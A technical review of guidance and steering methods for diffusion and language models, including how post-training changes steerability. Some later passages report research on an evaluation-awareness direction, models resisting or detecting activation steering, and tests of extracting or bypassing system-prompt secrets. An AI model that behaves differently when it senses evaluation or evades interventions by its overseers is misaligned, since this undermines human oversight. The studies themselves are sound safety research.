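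The sensitivity of the first step fits a finding in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025). Distilled versions of SDXL settled most of a picture's structure in their first step, while the original model took about 30 per cent of its steps to do so. Using the original model for the first step and a distilled one for the other three improved the FID from 15.52 to 10.79.

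### Do distilled models represent concepts differently?

The difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions is a direction, so it is possible to compare it before and after distillation. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, did this with 1,000 combinations of real images and noise levels, using nudity as the only concept. These are the average cosines between the directions, and how many times longer the few-step model's direction was:

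| Few-step model | Compared with | Cosine | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.30 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| FLUX Schnell | FLUX Dev | 0.07 | 2 to 5 |
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX Dev | 0.64 | about 1.4 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is the best evidence of a large change, because its teacher is known. FLUX Schnell's developer hasn't disclosed its teacher, so part of its apparent change could come from comparing it with the wrong model. Ziv and Sharif made FLUX SCFM themselves from FLUX Dev, using a lighter kind of distillation.

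Guidance built into the weights can explain the extra length. FLUX Dev takes the guidance scale as an input, and raising it from 1 to 3.5 made its direction 3.6 times as long. The directions in FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM had nearly the same length at equal scales, so the factor of 1.4 reflects the higher scale that FLUX SCFM normally uses.

This explanation accounts less well for the change in direction. If a student learned the guided prediction perfectly and kept the teacher's unconditional one, the difference between them would be longer but point the same way. Raising FLUX Dev's scale increased the cosine between its direction and FLUX Schnell's only from 0.055 to 0.068. Changes in the unconditional prediction may be part of the cause. The distillation methods in this study don't train it directly, but it depends on the same weights as the conditional prediction, so it changes when they do.

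Gandikota and Bau found that distillation made much less difference when they tested concepts another way. On SDXL, they trained concept sliders, which are small additions to the weights that each control one attribute, such as a person's age. They then added the sliders to four distilled versions without further training, and did the same with adapters for artistic styles. They measured the effect as the percentage change in CLIP score, a rating of how well a picture matches a description. Averaged over six attributes and styles, the change was 29 per cent in the original model and between 25 and 30 per cent in the distilled ones. Individual results varied more. The smile slider changed the score by 20 per cent in the original, 14 per cent in one distilled model and 34 per cent in another.

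The two studies used different models and measured different things. A slider changes the computation inside the network, while guidance depends on the difference between two finished predictions. A distilled model could keep its internal representation of age and still have an unconditional prediction that is useless for guidance. On this reading, distillation makes guidance less effective at controlling a concept but leaves the model's representation of that concept mostly intact.

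### Repairs inside the attention layers

If the internal representations survive, it makes sense to apply guidance there. In the attention layers, each part of the picture draws information from the words of the prompt. Chen and colleagues compute the output of these layers for the prompt, Z₊, and for a negative prompt, Z₋. Normalized attention guidance then works like this:

1. Push the output away from the negative prompt by computing Z₊ + φ(Z₊ − Z₋), where φ sets the strength.
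2. Add up the absolute values of the result at each position. If the sum is more than τ times the sum for Z₊, shrink the result to that limit.
3. Mix the result with Z₊, giving it a weight of α and Z₊ a weight of 1 − α.

If Z₊ = (3, 1), Z₋ = (1, 3) and φ = 4, the first step gives (11, −7), whose absolute values add to 18, compared with 4 for Z₊. With τ = 2.5, the limit is 2.5 × 4 = 10, so the second step shrinks the result to about (6.1, −3.9). With α = 0.25, the final output is about (3.8, −0.2). It has moved away from the negative prompt but is still close to values the next layers can handle.

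Chen and colleagues tested the method on six few-step models and on FLUX Dev at 25 steps, with "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt. Prompt alignment, FID and a human preference score improved in every model. In FLUX Schnell, the FID fell from 25.47 to 24.46. However, the method also improved the original SDXL, which was already using ordinary guidance. SDXL's preference score rose by 0.115, compared with 0.084 and 0.112 in two of its distilled versions. The scores therefore show a general gain in quality and are weak evidence that the method restores something distillation had removed.

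Guo and Du tested negative prompts more directly, with 200 prompt pairs that ask for an object without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. In their method, value sign flip, the model attends to both prompts at once but reverses the sign of the negative prompt's contribution, so the correction is strongest in the parts of the picture that most resemble the unwanted thing. The method scored 0.420 for leaving out the unwanted part, or 0.545 at a stronger setting. Earlier attention methods scored between 0.320 and 0.380 in few-step models, and ordinary guidance scored 0.300 in models not distilled for few steps.

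The researchers built this test themselves and made it deliberately hard, so the scores may not carry over to simpler requests. Still, a few-step model with the right method did better on it than an ordinary model with classifier-free guidance. Neither attention method needs a trained null condition, because both rely instead on the model's ability to interpret a second prompt.

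## Why can text models be guided without being trained for it?

A language model probably learns to predict text without a prompt as a side effect of ordinary pretraining. That would explain why Sanchez and colleagues could use classifier-free guidance on language models in 2023 without training them with condition dropout. Chat training always supplies a prompt, so it might remove this ability.

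### Dropping the prompt

Sanchez and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. For each new token, they ran the model twice, once on the whole text and once on only the last token of the prompt and whatever the model had written since. They combined the two sets of logits with the usual formula, u + γ(c − u), at γ = 1.5. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, without and with guidance:

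| Model | LAMBADA | ARC Easy | BoolQ | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 51.2 → 62.5 | 51.1 → 56.5 | 61.8 → 62.6 | 58.3 → 55.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 70.4 → 80.6 | 64.1 → 72.6 | 67.6 → 67.8 | 65.0 → 63.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 73.6 → 81.3 | 52.5 → 58.9 | 73.1 → 71.8 | 67.1 → 65.5 |
| LLaMA 65B | 79.1 → 84.0 | 79.7 → 84.2 | 84.8 → 83.0 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

Guidance improved the scores of all 15 models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. With guidance, LLaMA 7B scored higher than Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights and scored 77.9 per cent. On WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a word in a sentence refers to, all 15 models got worse, and the researchers could not explain why. Guidance roughly doubles the computation, so they also compared it with using a model twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine tests. Guidance did better on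 two of the others, and the larger model did better on the remaining two.

They attribute this to language models training on finite stretches of text. Within each stretch, the model learns to predict each next token, so it practises predicting from one token, from two tokens and so on. Many stretches also begin in the middle of a document, because developers cut long documents to fit. The model has therefore trained on inputs similar to an answer without its question. An image model, by contrast, doesn't train on empty captions unless its developer arranges it.

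Scores on LAMBADA and ARC Easy improved in every model of three families with different training data, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly. A direct test might train two copies of a model, restricting one to passages that start at the beginning of a document and never training it to predict from just a few tokens. Successful guidance is also weak evidence that the unprompted prediction is accurate, because a rough prediction can be enough, as it was for image models guided with random conditions. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes a text model, built on continuous vectors, that is deliberately trained to predict without the preceding text. Those predictions produced incoherent words on their own, but guidance with a scale of 2 produced sensible continuations.

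The BoolQ results look like a difference between families. Guidance raised accuracy or left it unchanged in GPT-2 and Pythia, but lowered it in all four LLaMA models. There is a simpler possible explanation than training. BoolQ's answers are "yes" or "no", so let L be the log odds of "yes" with the question and L₀ the log odds without it. Guidance changes the log odds to

γL − (γ − 1)L₀

If every question ends with the same token, L₀ is the same for all of them, and guidance only moves the point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes". At γ = 1.5, the model answers "yes" when L is greater than L₀/3. If the unprompted prediction favours "yes" by two to one, the model says "yes" only when its probability for that answer without guidance is at least 56 per cent. This helps a model that says "yes" too often but harms one that was already well balanced. The LLaMA models may have had less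 bias to correct.

### What chat training might change

Text without a prompt is ordinary in a base model's training, but not in the later training that produces a chat model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every stage of post-training uses a chat template, which puts special markers around each message to show who is speaking. In this format, a reply follows a user's message, so a reply with nothing before it may be unfamiliar to the finished model.

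Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, stating that instruction-tuned models always expect a prompt. Their reinforcement learning method needs two contrasting predictions to give more weight to the tokens most affected by the prompt. Instead of an empty prompt, they used the original question with an added instruction to answer incorrectly, which worked better than a generic prompt. This practical choice doesn't show how much chat training damages the unprompted prediction.

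Guidance can work in a chat model if the null condition is another prompt. Sanchez and colleagues tried this with GPT4All-J, whose system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) normally asks for an appropriate response. They changed it to ask for other kinds of response, such as a sad or enthusiastic one, and used the normal system prompt as the null condition. At γ = 3, people judging the responses blind thought the guided response followed the new instruction better 75 per cent of the time, and it was just as relevant to the user's message.

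Guidance does not replace instruction tuning. In Falcon 7B, guidance concentrated the base model's predictions on fewer tokens, to about the same degree as instruction tuning did, but the guided and instruction-tuned models favoured largely different tokens.

The closest thing to a measurement of how later training affects guidance comes from Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it further to obey system prompts, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. Their null condition was the same conversation without its system prompt. They also discarded any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, so that guidance could not promote a very unlikely one. These are the pass rates, in per cent, without guidance and at γ = 1.5:

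| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions, such as formatting rules | 66.6 → 75.5 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Distracting examples of other tasks | 63.3 → 78.2 | 81.3 → 82.1 |
| Attempts to extract or bypass an access code | 55.4 → 59.8 | 77.8 → 78.8 |
| Handwritten requests, some against the rules | 51.9 → 54.4 | 66.5 → 66.1 |
| Rules for games and security tasks | 62.3 → 61.8 | 85.3 → 84.7 |

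Guidance helped the further-trained model less, partly because that model had less room to improve. But on the test with distracting examples, guidance also removed a smaller share of its failures, only 4 per cent compared with about 41 per cent for the original model. The extra training may already have taught the model most of what guidance adds, since both push it towards responses that depend on the system prompt.

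Both versions were chat models, and the null condition kept the user's message, so this experiment can't show whether a chat model still predicts well without any prompt. Testing that would require comparing a base model with its chat version, both given an empty prompt, which none of these studies did.

### Hiding the prompt in a masked diffusion model

Masked diffusion language models provide a better test because they learn by predicting hidden text. In training, the model sees real text with a random share of the tokens replaced by masks, which are placeholders for unknown tokens, and predicts the missing ones. To generate text, it starts from a row of masks and replaces them with words over many steps, in any order.

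Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, guide these models by replacing every token of the prompt with a mask. They point out that pretraining already covers this case, because the model learns to predict from any combination of visible tokens. Training draws the masking rate uniformly from 0 to 100 per cent, so the chance that all k tokens of a prompt are masked is 1/(k + 1). This is about 9 per cent for a ten-token prompt, close to the usual rate of condition dropout in image models. For a 100-token prompt it is only about 1 per cent, and in most of those cases nearly all the rest of the text is masked too.

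In a model with 220 million weights, this kind of guidance raised accuracy on all eight tests the researchers tried. Accuracy rose most on OpenBookQA, from 27.0 to 34.2 per cent, and least on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 60.34 to 60.39 per cent.

They then fine-tuned a larger model, with 1.1 billion weights, on conversations between users and ChatGPT. One version was always given the full prompt during fine-tuning, while another was sometimes trained without it, as in condition dropout. On open-ended questions graded by GPT-4o, the first version scored 1.32 out of 10 without guidance and 1.60 when guided with a masked prompt. The second scored 1.53 with standard guidance. These scores are all low, and the gap between the two kinds of guidance is small. But guidance helped the first version even though its fine-tuning never included a masked prompt, so three passes through a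 set of complete conversations did not erase what the model had learned about missing prompts in pretraining. It is unknown whether the same is true of an ordinary chat model after much longer post-training.

The best substitute for a prompt depends on the kind of noise used in training. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that learn to repair text in which random tokens have replaced some of the real ones. These models have no masks, so the researchers used random tokens as the null condition. Random tokens carry no information for such a model because it has learned to treat them as noise. In a model with 1.1 billion weights, this method raised accuracy on LAMBADA from 26.5 to 32.6 per cent and on BoolQ from 60.3 to 62.1 per cent.

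The null condition doesn't have to hide the prompt in particular. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking*, choose a new one at every step for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model:

1. Predict every position from the current text.
2. Find the visible tokens at the positions where the model is least confident.
3. Mask those tokens and predict again.
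4. Use the second prediction as u in the guidance formula.

This method raised accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, by 3.9 percentage points over standard guidance, and success at Sudoku by 8.0 points. It is possible because the model has learned to work with any pattern of masks. Because the difference between the two predictions mainly reflects the uncertain tokens, the method makes the model re-evaluate those tokens more than it strengthens the effect of the prompt.

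### The same model needs guidance for some prompts only

Average scores don't show the large differences between prompts. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) tested the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA on 13 subtasks with 200 prompts each. Each subtask set a condition that software could check, such as including certain words or avoiding commas. For each prompt, the researchers made 24 attempts without guidance and 24 at each of eight guidance strengths, from γ = 1.5 to γ = 5. They then sorted the prompts into four groups by how success changed, though a few prompts fit none of them. The table gives the percentage of prompts in each group for six subtasks.

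| Subtask | Needs guidance | Succeeds without it | Harmed by it | Fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include ten given words | 93 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Use no commas | 90.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Express a given sentiment | 65.5 | 20 | 13.5 | 1 |
| Use a keyword a set number of times | 27.5 | 43.5 | 29 | 0 |
| Use a letter a set number of times | 27.5 | 41.5 | 12.5 | 13 |
| The hardest subtask, from the COLLIE test | 46.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 26.5 |

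The paper says that every subtask contained all four groups of prompts, but its detailed results differ slightly. Prompts that needed guidance and prompts that were harmed by it appeared in all 13 subtasks, but prompts that succeeded without guidance appeared in 12, and prompts that failed either way appeared in nine. The smaller groups may also be partly noise, because prompts were sorted using a threshold of 10 percentage points, and with 24 attempts at each strength, a difference of that size can easily arise by chance.

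These differences can't come from training history, because every prompt went to the same model. Someone comparing two models on a handful of prompts could therefore mistake a difference between prompts for one between models. But the model matters too. With Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model, 52 per cent of the prompts about letter counts needed guidance, compared with 27.5 per cent with LLaDA.

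Zhou and colleagues derive a condition for guidance to help at a single step. For weak guidance, with w = γ − 1,

change in the chance of success ≈ w × Cov(δ, q)

δ is how much guidance favours each possible next version of the text, and q is the chance of eventually succeeding from that version if guidance stops there. The covariance is positive when guidance tends to favour versions with a higher q, and negative when it tends to favour those with a lower q. Guidance exaggerates everything the prompt changes, which may include things that make the condition harder to meet. The formula explains only part of the benefit. When the researchers applied guidance only at the steps where they could detect a positive effect, most of the prompts that needed guidance fell short of their full success rate.

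The benefit of guidance often comes early in generation. The researchers estimated the earliest point at which they could switch guidance off for each prompt, and switching it off then never lowered a subtask's success rate by as much as 3 percentage points. For prompts about keywords, 70 per cent of the tokens were still masked at the typical switching point. On the sentiment task, switching guidance off early raised the success rate from 67 to 71 per cent.

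### Subtracting a second model

Guided decoding can also take its second prediction from a different model. In contrastive decoding, a strong model called the expert and a weaker one called the amateur both predict the next token. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) gives the score of a token as

(1 + β) × expert's logit − β × amateur's logit

This is the guidance formula with γ = 1 + β and the amateur's prediction in place of the unprompted one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and β is 0.5. The expert gives "Sydney" a logit of 4 and "Canberra" 3.8, while the amateur gives them 3 and 1. The scores are 4.5 for "Sydney" and 5.2 for "Canberra", so the contrast corrects the expert's mistake.

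It can also produce nonsense. If an irrelevant token has a logit of −2 from the expert and −20 from the amateur, its score is 7, the highest of any token. To prevent this, the method first discards every token whose probability under the expert is less than α times that of the expert's top choice. With α = 0.1, the lowest expert logit allowed here is 4 + log 0.1, or about 1.7.

Contrastive decoding relies on a small "amateur" model making the same mistakes as the larger "expert" model, but more strongly. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) explains that small models are more prone to repetition and to drifting off topic. Subtracting the amateur's predictions from the expert's therefore removes some of these errors. But an amateur with different weaknesses can push the expert away from good answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sensitivity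 to the choice of amateur among the method's drawbacks.

DExperts, introduced by Alisa Liu and colleagues in 2021, uses three models:

base model's logit + α × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit)

In this formula, α is the steering strength. The expert is a small model trained on text with the desired property, and the anti-expert is a similar model trained on text with the opposite property, such as toxic comments. Proxy-tuning applies the same arithmetic, with a small chat model as the expert and the same model before chat training as the anti-expert.

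The subtraction in proxy-tuning is meant to keep the small models' lack of knowledge out of the large model's answers. Suppose a large model's logit for a true answer is 3 higher than its logit for a false one. For the small model, this gap is −1 before chat training and −2 after it. Proxy-tuning gives the large model a gap of 3 + (−2 − (−1)) = 2, so it still answers correctly. If the anti-expert is instead an unrelated small model with a gap of 1, the result is 3 + (−2 − 1) = 0, a tie. The difference now includes every disagreement between the two small models, not just the effect of chat training.

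### When the models come from different families

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that contrastive decoding works with any pair of models, but the subtraction only makes sense if the two models share a vocabulary. One model might treat "Canberra" as a single token while another splits it in two, so there is no matching score to subtract. Models from different families usually have different vocabularies.

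*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines models that split text into different tokens by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B Instruct and OLMo 2 1B to proxy-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family. The combination consistently did better than either the Llama base model or the small OLMo chat model alone. The effect of one developer's post-training can therefore carry over to another developer's base model. However, Llama and OLMo both learned mostly from general text, so this is weaker evidence for models whose pretraining differs more.

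*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts the post-trained and pretrained versions of one model to write example responses. The contrast is meant to cancel out their shared pretraining and leave the ability to follow instructions. Other models then train on the text, so their vocabularies don't need to match the first model's.

A shared vocabulary isn't enough if the difference between the models doesn't isolate a skill. *Evidence-Aligned Local Composition of Discrete Experts for Sequence Restoration* (2026) combines the predictions of models that specialise in different kinds of text. For some of its tests, the researchers fine-tuned both specialists from the same 1.3-billion-weight model with the same recipe, so that the training data would be the main difference between them. They also tried two existing models from one family, Dream 7B for general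 text and Dream-Coder 7B for code, but that pair failed their check for specialisation. Models' names and shared family are therefore poor guides to whether their difference isolates a skill.

The clearest failure across model families is DoLa, which uses an earlier layer of the same model as the amateur. It failed in most families because that layer had little information to contrast with. A separate small model avoids this problem because it makes a complete prediction, but the two models' training still determines whether the difference between them is useful.

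## What do instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning do to steerability?

Post-training has no consistent effect on steerability. Models that share a pretraining run become easier to steer after some later stages and harder after others, and which stages help depends on the steering method and the behaviour. Da Silva and colleagues had already found that function vectors worked better in post-trained models, while task vectors worked equally well or worse. Researchers can examine each stage more closely using Olmo 3's public checkpoints.

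### An honesty test on seven versions of Olmo 3

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter base model and six versions trained from it, three in each of two branches. Both branches go through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The instruct branch trains the model for chat and includes explicit safety data. The reasoning branch trains it on written-out reasoning, then rewards correct answers in mathematics, code and science.

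AntiPaSTO does not add a fixed vector. It trains a small adapter for each model:

1. Write 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", each followed by the same unrelated text.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt. The difference within a pair gives a reference direction.
3. Train the adapter so that a setting of α = +1 moves this difference one way along the reference direction and α = −1 moves it the other way. Penalties apply if the model's next-token probabilities change too much or its preferences don't shift in order.
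4. Use a few separate examples to find out which sign makes the model more honest.

The adapter acts on matrices that write into the residual stream. For the strongest patterns in each matrix, it uses

W′(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ

V holds the input patterns that the matrix responds to, S the strength of each response, and U the corresponding outputs. Training learns ΔS, the changes in strength, and R(α), a rotation of the input patterns. Setting α to 0 removes both changes and restores the original model. This is a borderline case of steering because a user can switch it on and off at inference, but someone has to train it first.

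For the test, each model answered "Yes" or "No" to everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell the boss a white lie about being late. An answer flips if steering changes which option is more likely. Clark also added 40 control questions, on matters such as arithmetic and favourite colours, that honesty should not affect. The score combines three quantities:

net flips = intended flips − wrong flips (or 0 if this is negative)

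precision = net flips ÷ (net flips + flips on control questions)

recall = net flips ÷ number of honesty questions

Suppose there are 100 honesty questions, and steering flips 15 the intended way, 5 the wrong way and 10 control questions. The net is 10, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.1. Their harmonic mean is 0.167, or a score of 16.7. The full score also gives more weight to flips where the model was originally confident, and penalises steering that moves the probabilities only weakly. These are the results, with the flips in per cent:

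| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Steering score | Intended flips | Wrong flips | Control flips | Score with a prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Instruct, supervised | 1.8 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 24.1 | 10.8 |
| Instruct, preference | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruct, reinforcement | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning, supervised | 4.2 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
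| Reasoning, preference | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning, reinforcement | 6.4 | 14.5 | 0.8 | 22.5 | 0.0 |

Taken at face value, steerability falls throughout the instruct branch. In the reasoning branch it falls after preference tuning and recovers after reinforcement learning.

These effects are all small. The same method scores 31.2 on Gemma 3 1B, so even the best Olmo version is hard to steer with it. Clark reports a typical standard deviation of 5 to 7 points between runs that differ only in random seed, which is larger than most of the gaps in the table. The method also often fails on models with more than 4 billion weights unless someone adjusts its settings. A low score for one version of Olmo could therefore mean that the adapter trained poorly, and a few more runs could change how the versions rank.

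The highest score may not reflect control over honesty in particular, because the adapter shifted answers to unrelated questions at least as much as answers to the honesty questions. In the final reasoning model, going from α = −1 to α = +1 raised the log odds of the honest answer by 0.8, of the correct answer in arithmetic by 1.0, and of one option in the arbitrary preference questions by 1.6.

Prompting the supervised instruct model to be honest or dishonest gave a score of 10.8, the highest in the table. After preference tuning, the prompt flipped more answers the wrong way (7.4 per cent) than the intended way (3.3 per cent), so its score fell to zero. Control by prompt seems to have changed at that stage, whether or not steering did.

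### Does post-training narrow what a model represents?

Clark proposes that post-training narrows the model's internal representations. Clark also proposes that safety training adds filters near the output that block attempts to make the model play a different character, while reasoning training leaves the internal structure more flexible.

If narrowing made models harder to steer, the base model should be the easiest to steer, but it scored zero. The filters are also a poor explanation. Clark argues elsewhere in the paper that internal steering bypasses them by acting earlier in the network, and if it does, they can't be what weakens it.

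*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured narrowing directly by tracking the effective rank of the activations in Tülu 3.1 8B, another model with public checkpoints. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the activations spread over. It is 100 if they vary equally along 100 perpendicular directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one. Effective rank fell steadily during reinforcement learning, in sharp contrast to supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

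Reinforcement learning narrowed the model's behaviour too. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model did better than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. The predecessor's answers were more varied, which helped when it had enough attempts.

In Clark's reasoning branch, however, the reinforcement learning stage restored steerability. The two results come from different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they make it unlikely that narrowing alone makes models harder to steer. There is also no strong reason to expect it to, because adding a vector for honesty requires one usable direction for honesty, and a model could lose many others without losing that one.

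Post-training hardly narrows the weights. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after 29 post-training steps in several model families. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left the singular values (the strengths in S) almost unchanged. In Olmo 2 7B, preference tuning after supervised fine-tuning changed a measure of how many patterns dominate each matrix by about 0.02 per cent. Post-training mainly changed which directions the matrices act on. Activations could still narrow, since they also depend on the inputs, but these results suggest checking whether directions turn.

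### Which stage turns a concept's direction?

In Olmo 3, the direction that separates talking to a real user from talking to an evaluator changes almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, and barely at all afterward. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built this direction from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They did this for the base model and again after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 (about 44 degrees) with the later ones in the 7-billion-weight model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the 32-billion-weight model. The three later directions had cosines of at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees) with one another.

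This comparison can't show whether supervised fine-tuning turns directions because of its objective or because it comes first. The base model had never been trained as a chat assistant, so any first stage of that training might have turned them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, separated the two possibilities by starting both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They studied repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy. For each behaviour, they picked out a few dozen neurons that predicted it and found the main directions in which those neurons varied. They then trained the model to show more or less of the behaviour and measured how far these directions had turned. Supervised fine-tuning turned them by 25 degrees on average, and preference tuning by 8 degrees. Preference tuning after supervised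 fine-tuning did not turn the directions back, and they ended up about 33 degrees from those in the base model.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite a behaviour's internal geometry, while preference tuning changes how the model uses the geometry it already has. Their results support a weaker claim, because preference tuning also changed the behaviour much less. On one of their behaviour measures, supervised fine-tuning gave a score of 0.89 when they trained for more sycophancy and 0.44 when they trained for less. With preference tuning, the scores were 0.37 and 0.34. Training that barely changes a behaviour would probably leave its directions unchanged, whatever the objective. A fairer test would compare the two methods after each had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

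Post-training also changes the directions for some concepts more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their supervised and final versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. The direction separating true statements from false ones was very similar before and after post-training, but the direction for refusing harmful requests was not. A truthfulness vector from the base model therefore transfers to the post-trained model much better than a refusal vector does. This is probably because a model learns a lot about true and false statements from ordinary text but learns to refuse requests mostly in post-training.

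### The same direction can have a different effect

Training can make a direction more or less useful for steering even when the direction itself doesn't change. Heidari and colleagues added their direction to the activations, scaled to each model's average activation length. Another language model then graded the responses from 0 to 3 for how clearly they mentioned being evaluated.

In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, the largest effect grew at every training stage and reached about 0.7 points in the reasoning model. In the 32-billion-weight version, the effect was strongest in the base model, shrank after supervised fine-tuning, stayed about the same through preference tuning and grew again after reasoning training, to about 0.2 points. Only the smaller model matches the paper's abstract, which describes steering effects as growing at every successive stage.

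Since the direction turned by less than 4 degrees after supervised fine-tuning, the later changes must come from how the rest of the network responds to it, or from how likely the model already was to mention evaluation. Without steering, the small base model mentioned it in 0.3 per cent of responses and the small reasoning model in 6.5 per cent. The same push changes the probability of a rare behaviour less, as Shafran and Geva's formula showed. Adding 2 to the log odds of a mention would raise the first rate to only 2.2 per cent but the second to 34 per cent.

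That could explain the whole rise in the 7-billion-weight model, but it makes the larger model's result more puzzling. There too, the base model mentioned evaluation least often, in 0.9 per cent of responses, yet steering worked best on it. The settings may account for some of the difference. Heidari and colleagues tried only layers in the middle third of the larger model, so a stage whose best layer lay elsewhere would look hard to steer. For the small reasoning model, they list strengths of up to 2.4, compared with 1.0 for the earlier stages, so its larger effect may partly reflect stronger steering.

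These results conflict with Clark's on preference tuning. Clark found that it reduced steerability in both branches, while Heidari and colleagues found that it made the small model easier to steer and had no effect on the large one. Both studies found that reasoning models were easier to steer after reinforcement learning than just before it. This is the most consistent finding about Olmo 3, although one of the two measurements is noisy and the other may depend on how readily the model mentions evaluation without steering.

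A wider comparison shows no common direction of change. Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly a behaviour's log odds respond to an intervention on its neurons in ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The table shows five of the pairs:

| Model family | Repetition, base → tuned | Sycophancy, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
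| Mistral 7B | 0.17 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.07 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 → 0.18 | 0.10 → 0.25 |

For repetition, the tuned model was more sensitive in seven of the ten pairs and less sensitive in three. For sycophancy, it was more sensitive in two, less sensitive in six and the same in two. Many of the differences are small, and each developer used its own data and mixture of stages, so the table can't show what any one stage does. It does show that post-training doesn't consistently make models harder or easier to steer.

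### Models that correct themselves while being steered

Some models correct themselves partway through a steered answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a vector associated with body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

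Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of about 4,900 steered responses. The rate was below 1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering, so steering triggered the restarts.

The cause of the difference between models is unclear. Llama 3.3 70B is by far the largest of the five, but it also differs in architecture or training, and McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. They also steered it earlier in the network, 41 per cent of the way up compared with 48 to 62 per cent for the others, which gave it more layers in which to recover. All five were chat models, so the study can't show whether post-training created the behaviour.

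Llama 3.3 70B can correct itself after reading its own off-topic text, without having to detect the steering vector. When given the beginning of a derailed answer with steering switched off, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and the restarts nearly always improved the answer. In the matching steered cases, it restarted in 2 to 3 per cent, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Steering therefore interfered with self-correction.

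Once it had restarted, though, the model stayed on topic better than its recent text alone would predict. It scored 54.5 for relevance after its own correction. When the researchers instead gave it a relevant passage of the same length and let it continue under steering, it scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 for a steered response without such a passage. This is only weak evidence of an internal defence, because the wording of the correction may simply be better context than an ordinary passage.

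McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction. Training on more of these examples made the model restart its answer more often under steering, but the share of restarts that led to a better answer stayed the same. The examples did not include steering, so the model was not trained to write a good answer while a steering vector was applied.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), the best of seven fine-tuned models detected 95.5 per cent of the vectors added for concepts it had not seen in training. The training also made the models easier to steer. The success rate of steering towards particular wrong answers to factual questions rose in all five models tested, by between 4 percentage points in Qwen2.5 7B and 25 in Gemma 2 9B.

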